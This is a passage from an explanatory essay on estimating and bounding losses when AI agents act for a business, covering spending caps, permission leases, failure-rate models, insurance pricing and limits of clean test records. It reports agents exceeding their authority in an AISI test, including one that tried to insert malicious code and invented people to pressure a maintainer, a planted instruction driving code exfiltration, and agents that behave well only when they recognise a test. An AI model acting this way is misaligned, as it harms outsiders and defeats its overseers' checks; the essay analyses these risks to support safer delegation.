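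A cap of $5,000 a day in the payment system limits the loss even if nobody notices the fault. The agent reaches the cap after 25 refunds, or 50 minutes at 30 an hour, so the shop loses $5,000 that day instead of $48,000. The shop should check how its payment system counts a day. If the count restarts at midnight, an 8-hour fault that begins at eight in the evening can use up two days' allowance and cost $10,000. The long weekend touches four calendar days, so a fault lasting through it could cost $20,000. If the cap applied to any 24-hour period instead, these losses would be limited to $5,000 and $15,000.

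### Losses with no natural ceiling

Neither formula helps much with information. An agent can read a customer file in seconds, before anyone can revoke its access, and revoking it afterwards doesn't bring back the copy. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after its release "putting strings on information", and found that systems that did this were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. They also warned that someone who is allowed to see only averages can sometimes work out the individual figures behind them.

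The shop can still bound the number of customer files leaked. If its database releases at most 50 files a day to the agent, the agent can leak at most 50 files a day. This doesn't bound the cost of each file, but stating a limit of 50 files is more honest than guessing a dollar figure, and the shop can still lower that limit.

Harm to third parties is also hard to cap. The shop can limit how many messages the agent sends and which subjects it may write about, but the harm from a single piece of wrong advice about a faulty heater may have no known maximum. A contract can change who pays for that harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent either takes on full liability for everything that follows or stops and asks a human to renew its authority. Shifting liability doesn't make the customer safer, and it protects the shop only if whoever is liable for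 the agent can pay.

### One office key and two couriers

The value of access also depends on what the holder can do with it. In *Delegation Accounting*, another page on Gooen's site, Alice pays a courier named Bob to deliver a gem worth $1,000. There is a 2% chance he loses it and a 1% chance he steals it, so her expected loss is $30. She then gives him a key to her office so he can collect gems while she is out. The office also contains her client list and supplier contracts.

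If Bob notices only the gem, the key adds $10 to Alice's expected loss, for a total of $40. If he knows the trade, the key and the office are the same, but he could sell a copy of the client list for $15,000 or the contracts for $8,000. *Delegation Accounting* then puts the cost of the key at $5,000 or more, for a total of at least $5,030.

The amounts the page calls exposures are expected losses, and it does not show how it calculates the $5,000. The sale prices are also what Bob would gain, and Alice could lose more or less than that. The example is still a good argument against the common shortcut of valuing access by what its present holder seems able to do with it. Alice probably can't judge Bob's abilities accurately, so a worst case has to assume the clever Bob. With an agent, the vendor can replace a weak model with a strong one behind the same login, which immediately adds harm modes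 without changing any permissions.

Alice's insurer says that she can limit Bob's access, limit his ability to exploit it, or increase what he stands to lose by stealing. It says people usually think only of access, although the other two are often cheaper. That may be true of couriers, but the threat of punishment is a weak control on an AI agent, which, as Parkinson and colleagues put it, has no fear of audit. Even with Bob, the threat makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce what he could take. But if Alice holds a $2,000 bond from Bob, she can keep it after a theft, so it counts as recovery that he can't prevent. The insurer's biggest single discount, 70%, is for a separate delivery room, which keeps Bob out of the office.

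### Narrowing access task by task

A delivery room works because Bob always does the same job, but an agent may summarise a discussion in the morning and change code in the afternoon. If its permissions cover both tasks, it has more access than either one needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only.

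Tomašev and colleagues propose restricting an agent's access more tightly when the stakes are higher. An agent could have standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only for the duration of a task that requires it, with human approval where appropriate. Each permission would also cover only particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a table. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, doesn't support such narrow permissions, because a caller gets either all of a tool's functions or none. They sketch a token that would let an agent read one folder and nothing else. An agent could also tighten the token's limits before passing it to another agent. The system would cancel an agent's tokens if the agent's reputation fell suddenly or a monitor flagged odd behaviour.

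The paper proposes a design and reports no tests. Most of the design would lower a worst-case bound, since the agent could reach less and for a shorter time, but its proposal to give well-reputed agents more freedom would raise the bound. A good record is evidence about how often an agent fails, while wider access increases the loss one failure can cause, so the worst case would grow as the record improved.

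In a more detailed scheme from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent begins with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to an envelope set by its owner. A ceiling forbids certain combinations altogether. For example, based on a rule from Meta, a session can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction, fetch private data and send it out. The session stays labeled with each kind of access even after the agent gives it up, because the agent may still retain what it read.

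Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and the agent pays for it from a budget for every minute it holds it:

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

Here w is the power of a permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings. The multiplier s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three forbidden labels and 3 when it has two. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with recent requests, including refused ones. The budget refills at a steady rate, and if it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every extra permission. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses, so it can choose a route that uses less or return a permission early.

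Whatever the agent does with this information, the extra power it holds, added up over time, can't exceed a fixed amount:

power × minutes ≤ budget at the start + refill + any top-ups the owner approves

In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The agent can therefore use at most 900 units in an hour, enough for read access to 15 repositories for the whole hour.

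These results come from a short simulation whose parameters were chosen to make the behaviour visible. In one task, an agent repairs a failing build. It reads the code first, requests write access once it knows what to change, and returns both permissions after the fix. This uses 93 units of budget and 6 minutes of write access, compared with 240 units and 20 minutes if it had requested everything at the start. In the other task, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. The ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish through a public repository. The owner receives one request covering 22 more repositories, instead of 22 separate requests.

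The simulation shows that the rules fit together, but it is no evidence that real agents respond to prices. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The guarantee can hold even if agents ignore prices, but it requires that every route the agent can use passes through the issuer, along with correct labels on every tool, a baseline that respects the ceiling, and revocation within a known time. Routing everything through the issuer is the most demanding requirement, and whether real systems meet it is a separate question.

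Another problem is that the budget is measured in minutes, while the loss depends on how many repositories are compromised. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so the eight private repositories are just as compromised after 11 minutes as after 18. The paper concedes that its bound "limits exposure rather than harm" and recommends that anything irreversible go under the ceiling or require approval each time. In the simulated attack, the ceiling rather than the budget stopped the private code from getting out.

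### The cost in useful work

A principal can probably remove a lot of access before any work suffers, because much of it is unneeded. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Some unused permissions are there for emergencies, so the true excess is smaller than these figures suggest.

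After that, limits begin to block things people want. During a recall of 1,000 products at $40 each, the shop's cap of $5,000 lets the agent pay 125 customers on the first day, and the other 875 have to wait. An employee can raise the cap for the recall, as long as the agent can't raise it itself. A fraudster can also claim the full $5,000 early in the morning, leaving nothing for honest customers. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that their budget has the same weakness, and they class exploiting it as an attack on availability. Their ceiling can also block legitimate work. A programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository needs an exception from the owner or a trusted process that cleans the code first. Starting a new session doesn't help if it picks up the same labels.

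Asking a human to approve each request for more access keeps the work moving but can weaken the limit. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Tomašev and colleagues expect people who see too many requests to start approving them without much thought, and a principal can't rely on approval to cap the loss if people approve every request.

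Exceptions also make the rules harder to check. According to Hardy, each new clause at Tymshare that let programs open more files created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be as small and simple as possible, but they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

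Some jobs need access that could cause an unacceptable loss. An agent that repairs the shop's live database has to be able to change it. Engineers usually divide such a job, so that the agent prepares the repair on a copy and an employee applies it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of arrangement to a safe-deposit box with two keys, where no single accident or deception is enough to open it. The employee has to spend time on every repair, including the great majority that would have gone well anyway.

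Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the agent gets a repair wrong, which a worst-case bound doesn't measure. Two agents under the same $5,000 cap have the same worst-case daily loss, even if one wastes $50 a year and the other reaches the cap every week.

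## Estimating the expected loss from how often and how badly agents fail

An agent that reaches its $5,000 cap every week costs the shop $260,000 a year. To choose between agents or decide whether an extra check is worth paying for, the shop needs to know the average loss as well as the cap.

Averages are most useful when an agent does the same kind of work many times. Over thousands of refunds, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the shop pays close to the expected loss. The shop can also compare the average loss with what the agent saves. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. If the shop instead compared the savings with the worst case of $150,000 a month (30 days at the cap), it would probably never delegate refunds.

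### Frequency and severity

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = number of tasks × probability of harm per task × mean residual loss per harm

Suppose the agent handles 5,000 cases a month and 0.3% of them end in harm, which makes 15 harms. Of every 100 harms, 99 are small mistakes that cost $50 each, and one is a fraud that uses up the day's $5,000 cap. The mean loss per harm is $99.50, and the expected loss is

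5,000 × 0.003 × $99.50 = $1,492.50 a month

Actuaries usually give the number of harms and the size of each one a distribution of its own. This is the frequency-severity model. If N is the number of harms in the month and X₁, X₂ and so on are their costs, the total loss is

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

When the costs all follow one distribution and don't depend on N, the expected loss is E(N) × E(X), the same product as before. The usual first assumption is that N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady rate. The variance of L is then E(N) × E(X²), which gives the shop a standard deviation of about $1,950, more than the mean loss. The spread is wider when harms come in batches, for instance because one faulty update affects every case.

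About half of the $1,492.50 comes from the fraud, although it happens only once in six or seven months. The frequency of harms is usually easier to estimate than their severity. After three months, the shop's records would show about 45 harms, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 30%. But there is a 64% chance that none of them would be a fraud, and the shop would then estimate its expected loss at about $750 a month, half the true figure.

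With both halves of the estimate, the shop can compare safeguards. A second check of the order number that prevents half of the small mistakes saves $371 a month. Lowering the cap to $2,500 saves $375 a month, because each fraud then costs half as much. Ranking them by worst-case bound would put the lower cap far ahead, since it halves the bound and the second check leaves it unchanged, but their average savings are nearly equal. If the check costs 5 cents a case, or $250 a month, it still saves a net $121 a month.

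### Failed tasks and harmful ones

Most published figures about agents are success rates on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that a pass or fail leaves out the value of the assets at risk, the cost of intervening and the chance of a very large loss. To get from failure to harm, the shop needs two more probabilities:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) + P(success) × P(harm given success)

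Suppose the agent fails in 4% of cases. It usually hands the customer to an employee, and only 1 failure in 20 costs the shop anything, so costly failures make up 0.2% of all cases. Xu and colleagues note that customer-service agents may fail because company policy prevents them from acting, and such failures often cost little. The second part of the formula covers successful cases that still cause a loss, which are easier to forget. In 1 of every 1,000 successful cases, the agent pays the right refund but includes another customer's address in its message. That adds about 0.1% and brings the total to the 0.3% used above.

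If the shop treated every failure as a harm, it would expect 200 harms a month and a loss of $19,900, more than 13 times the correct estimate. It would also overlook a third of the actual harms. If a new model fails half as often, the failure rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the probability of harm falls only from 0.3% to 0.2%, provided the other probabilities stay the same.

### Failure rates and the length of the task

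A principal without records can start estimating the failure rate from the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to get from this figure to the success rate at any other length. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already come. Success then falls exponentially with the length t of the task:

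P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord explained this by treating a long task as a series of smaller ones, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. He presented the model as a rough regularity in METR's data and left open whether it applies to other tasks.

The model makes a prediction that METR's results can test. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon.

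| Agent's model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord used the first row in his paper and considered the difference within the margin of error. The second row, from METR's original set of tasks, fits the model much less well. At 27 minutes, a constant hazard implies a failure rate of 6%, but METR's figure is 20%. A principal who relied on the formula for tasks of that length would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about three, and the expected loss by the same factor if harm is proportional to failure.

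METR reads both horizons off a curve fitted to noisy results, so one agent's figures aren't conclusive. But other agents show the gap too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper Ord started from, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, where a constant hazard implies about three. However, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested the exponential form that a constant hazard implies on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found that real models come fairly close to it.

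In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. With that value, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to 27 but still too long. Ord was puzzled that this model's estimated k was no lower than that of other agents.

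A falling hazard would help on long tasks, because an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But the same curve can arise when the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent then succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would imply 26% success on four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 41%, because most of the successes come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

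*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves can't distinguish the two explanations, and uses repeated runs instead. Under a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In general, the longer task is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is 1 for a constant hazard and higher for a rising one. For the most capable models in METR's data, the median estimates of k give a multiple of only 1.3 to 1.4, which points towards a hazard that rises during a task. None of Zhao's main analyses gave significant evidence of a falling hazard.

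The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker than the evidence against inferring that it falls. The evidence for a rise depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and it disappears in the newer data when Zhao keeps only tasks that people completed while being timed. Zhao also offers a more mundane explanation, that the time a task takes people is only a rough measure of how difficult it is for an agent. Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In an analysis Zhao cites, all the runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Rerunning an agent after a failure will therefore probably help less than its average success rate suggests.

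For the shop, the disagreement about curves matters most for short tasks, because a refund takes a person only a few minutes and the agent has to get nearly all of them right. Starting from the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The agent's success rate on 500 of the shop's own refunds would be a better guide than either curve.

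### Ten bad runs out of 122

Testers can also count harmful behaviour directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents built on seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

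Ten bad runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.0% to about 15%. The lower end is the rate at which ten or more bad runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which ten or fewer would be equally rare.

This calculation treats the runs as independent draws with one common rate, and they were neither. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so a single bad run may have led to others. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval suggests. The models also differed greatly:

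| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The same method gives an interval of 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 alone. The 8.2% is an average over AISI's mix of models, so it is of little use to a principal who delegates to only one of them.

Even a precise figure would not be a deployment rate, because the test conditions probably made bad behaviour more common than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left the internet open, and the agents were not told to leave outsiders alone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.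 If the shop applied 8.2% to its 5,000 monthly cases, it would expect 410 unsanctioned actions a month, an absurd figure for an agent that only issues refunds.

The count also doesn't measure severity. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the average loss in the sample was close to zero, but ten cases without damage are weak evidence that the next one would be harmless. In several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human. The test does establish that this harm mode exists, and AISI concludes that the agents got into it while trying to complete the challenge. A benchmark that scored only the solution could have counted such a run as a success.

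### From expected loss to premium

An insurer turns an expected loss into a price by adding a loading, an extra charge for running costs, profit and the capital that it has to hold in case claims exceed the average:

premium = expected claims × (1 + loading)

Expected claims are lower than expected losses, because the customer usually pays the first part of each loss (the deductible) and the insurer pays no more than a limit. Suppose the shop buys a policy with a $500 deductible and a $4,000 limit per loss. The $50 mistakes never reach the deductible. A $5,000 fraud exceeds it by $4,500, of which the insurer pays $4,000. At 0.15 frauds a month, expected claims are $600 a month, and with a 25% loading the monthly premium is $750.

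| Average per month | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Small mistakes | $742.50 | $742.50 |
| Fraud losses the shop bears | $750 | $150 |
| Premium | $0 | $750 |
| Total | $1,492.50 | $1,642.50 |

Insurance raises the shop's average monthly cost by $150 (the loading) but reduces its loss from a fraud from $5,000 to $1,000. A principal who looked only at expected loss would never buy insurance at this price. A principal might still buy it to avoid large losses, because expected loss doesn't show how large a single loss can be.

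### The Agentic Risk Standard

The shop's policy covers a whole month of work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which prices each job separately. The standard divides jobs by what the customer hands over before anyone can check the result.

In a *fee-only* job, such as making a set of slides, the customer risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it when the work passes an agreed check. In a *fund-involving* job, such as a currency trade, the agent needs the customer's money before there is anything to check, so holding back the fee is not enough. An underwriter can take on the risk. It charges the customer a premium, may require the agent's provider to put up collateral, and reimburses the customer if a covered failure occurs.

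Hua and colleagues give an example in which an agent converts $10 to Canadian dollars. The customer pays a $0.20 premium and the provider posts $1 of collateral, which leaves the underwriter with $9 at risk. At that premium, the underwriter breaks even if about 1 job in 45 loses the full $10.

They tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 fund-involving jobs. The sums at stake were mostly small, with a median of about $55 and a few very large ones, and the chance of failure varied from job to job around a mean of 15%. The underwriter required more collateral for riskier jobs and charged

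premium = probability of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

Customers estimated the risk from 100 noisy past outcomes and bought cover if their own expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the required amount rose. When a provider refused, half the customers went ahead without cover and the rest cancelled.

With no loading, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without underwriting, but the underwriter lost 1,412. With a loading of 100%, customers chose cover for 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. A loading of just 10% was enough to give the underwriter a profit of 3,419.

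A premium without a loading is too low because an insurer with no margin and little capital goes broke as soon as it has bad luck. Hua and colleagues take the deficit of 1,412 as proof of this conclusion, but it doesn't prove it. By their own formulas, the expected profit on each covered job is exactly zero when the underwriter knows the true risk and adds no loading. The deficit was therefore bad luck in one simulated history, and another could have ended with a surplus.

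Varying the underwriter's accuracy produced a more worrying result. When the underwriter missed every risky job, its prices looked low, customers chose cover for 82% of jobs, and it lost 67,483. High demand for a policy may therefore just mean that the seller has underestimated the risk. Customers' losses fell sharply, but only because the simulation assumed that the underwriter would keep paying after its money ran out. Hua and colleagues say they did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and they consider estimating those rates, rather than handling payments, to be the bottleneck.

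### Pricing from what the agent did

Looking at what agents do on the job can improve the estimates. Xu and colleagues propose a version of this called trace-economic underwriting, where a trace is the log of an agent's tool calls and messages. The unit of insurance is the combination of one customer, one task and one trace. A command to delete a table may be harmless on a test system and ruinous in a bank, so a single price for every user of a product will be wrong for most of them.

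The method scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. An action that can be fully undone scores zero whatever its other scores. Fixed rules then combine the scores with the customer's assets to give a probability of a claim p and a severity S:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[ min( max(S − D, 0), C ) ]

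D is the deductible and C is the limit, as in the shop's policy. The customer keeps a share ρ of the loss, and v discounts losses that the trace does not clearly attribute to the agent. The premium adds an ordinary loading and a separate charge proportional to the 95% expected shortfall, so a customer who could have a very large loss pays more than another with the same average loss.

In a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 tasks, prices based only on the product were wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces were wrong by $569. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 under product-only pricing, and they left the pool when they had the choice. The remaining customers were riskier on average, so the price had to rise. The size of the improvement is not very informative, because the "true" losses came from the same kind of rules as the prices and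 the prices were therefore bound to fit them well. In a separate check on 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score predicted failure only modestly, ranking a failed run above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results on control are more useful to a principal than those on pricing. Better pricing did not reduce the large losses, since a premium only changes who pays. The losses fell when the system used the trace to decide which actions a reviewer should see before they took effect. The system intervenes when a review would reduce expected claims by at least as much as the review costs. On 1,000 real coding traces, this cut the 95% expected shortfall by 72% while sending 18.8% of tasks to review. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51.3% of tasks.

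The 72% reduction is in estimated dollar losses. The traces were real, but the severities came from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a body of settled claims involving agents. In an audit, experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, not the size of the losses. They present the work as evidence about which policies do better, not as a source of final rates. They also limit it to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because there is no comparable past data for estimating p when an agent may do anything.

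### What insurers cover and exclude

Many businesses already have some insurance against agents that they didn't buy on purpose. Older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it, which insurers call silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says this is likely to cause legal disputes and keeps insurers from seeing how much AI risk they have taken on.

Insurers are now removing some of this coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest exclusion removes a company's general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. If the shop's agent gave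 a customer dangerous advice about a faulty heater, a policy with this exclusion would not pay for any resulting injury.

Cover also depends on whether a business operates the agent or is harmed by it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, considers an agent that breaks into another company's systems. The victim's cyber policy may well cover the loss, because typical wordings include unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The operator is less well protected, because its own cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on others, and cover for professional errors generally requires an allegation that the operator itself did something wrong.

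Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The American insurer Cowbell has announced one for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents, due on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy applies when AI systems exceed their authority, act without a required approval or expose data, and it may pay for misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. These events and losses are similar to the shop's harm modes.

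The largest AI insurance policies are still small compared with the largest risks. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars or more. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Insurers often base the terms of AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, so their prices have the same weakness as AISI's 8.2%.

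*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk, including that its probability and severity can be assessed and that its maximum possible loss is bounded. An insurer therefore wants to know both the average and the worst-case loss before it sells a policy. The shop can provide both figures for its refund account but has neither for the agent's promises to customers. An insurer that covered those promises anyway would cap its payments, and the shop would bear any loss above the cap.

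## Deciding when the chance of a large loss cannot be estimated

The shop loses $5,000 to fraud about once every six or seven months, so it can eventually estimate the rate of fraud from its records. It has no such records for a $1 million harm that has never happened. The frequency-severity model still requires a probability for that harm, and the shop's only evidence may be tests in which the agent did nothing wrong.

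### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has the same probability p of causing the harm on every task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians reject every value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

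(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Multiplying the bound by $1 million gives the highest expected loss per task that the clean run leaves open:

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
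| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 |

At 5,000 cases a month, the shop would need 50 years of flawless work to reach the last row.

The true probability may well be zero, so the $10,000 in the first row is not an estimate of the loss. But 300 tasks are too few to tell a harmless agent from a dangerous one. An agent with a 1 in 200 chance of causing the harm on each task would cost $5,000 a task on average, yet it would have a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without causing the harm.

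### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Two papers from 1993 examined it in software whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years. A single failure would also be too little data for a good estimate.

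Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed a military-style command and control system through testing. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Tests find the frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

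An agent's tasks are easier to test than a flight, because a tester can run many of them at once on simulated customers. Butler and Finelli found a similar exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the one-in-a-billion standard in 1.3 years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right. If a simulated refund costs 10 cents to run and check, 3 million of them cost $300,000, which is too much for one shop but which a vendor with thousands of customers could afford.

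But the vendor's result might not hold for a particular shop. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

A shop might hope to reduce the chance of missing a harmful action to one in a million by having a second agent check the first. If each agent misses a harmful action once in 1,000 times, and they fail independently, both miss it once in a million. Butler and Finelli studied this idea for separately written versions of a program and concluded that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low probabilities. The shop would have to test the pair about 3 million times to show that both agents fail together only once in a million.

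### Updates, adversaries and agents that recognise tests

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but for an AI agent it often changes. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, which can make a program less reliable by any amount. They saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures. A new model changes far more than a repair does. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the shop never sees more than 15,000 cases from any one version, and its bound never falls below 1 in 5,000, or $200 a task. Some of the evidence from the old model probably carries over to a similar new one, but the shop can't tell how much from the clean record.

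Fraudsters cause a different problem because they choose which complaints to send. If one complaint in a million is worded in a way that makes the agent pay out, tests with ordinary complaints will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds that wording can send it every day. The chance of a loss then depends on how hard fraudsters search, which can't be estimated from a random sample of past complaints.

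An agent that can tell a test from real work weakens the bound even more. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on its failure probability in real work is 99% instead of 1%. The shop could make up for this with 100 times as many tests, but only if it knew how often the agent recognised them.

Agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task, so 30 runs on each of ten tasks are much weaker evidence than one run on each of 300 tasks.

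### Forecasting from near misses

A test in which an agent causes no harm does not show how close it came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure this. A language model picks its words at random, according to probabilities it calculates. A tester with access to those probabilities can work out the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for the model to give it. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

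The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

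A straight line here means that the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows by a constant factor. For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows 100-fold, so the line predicts 10⁻² for the most dangerous query in 100,000. The tester can therefore predict a 1% chance of harm without having seen a harmful answer. The line has some theoretical support, because the extremes of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale.

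Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, some with only 100 test queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

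They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

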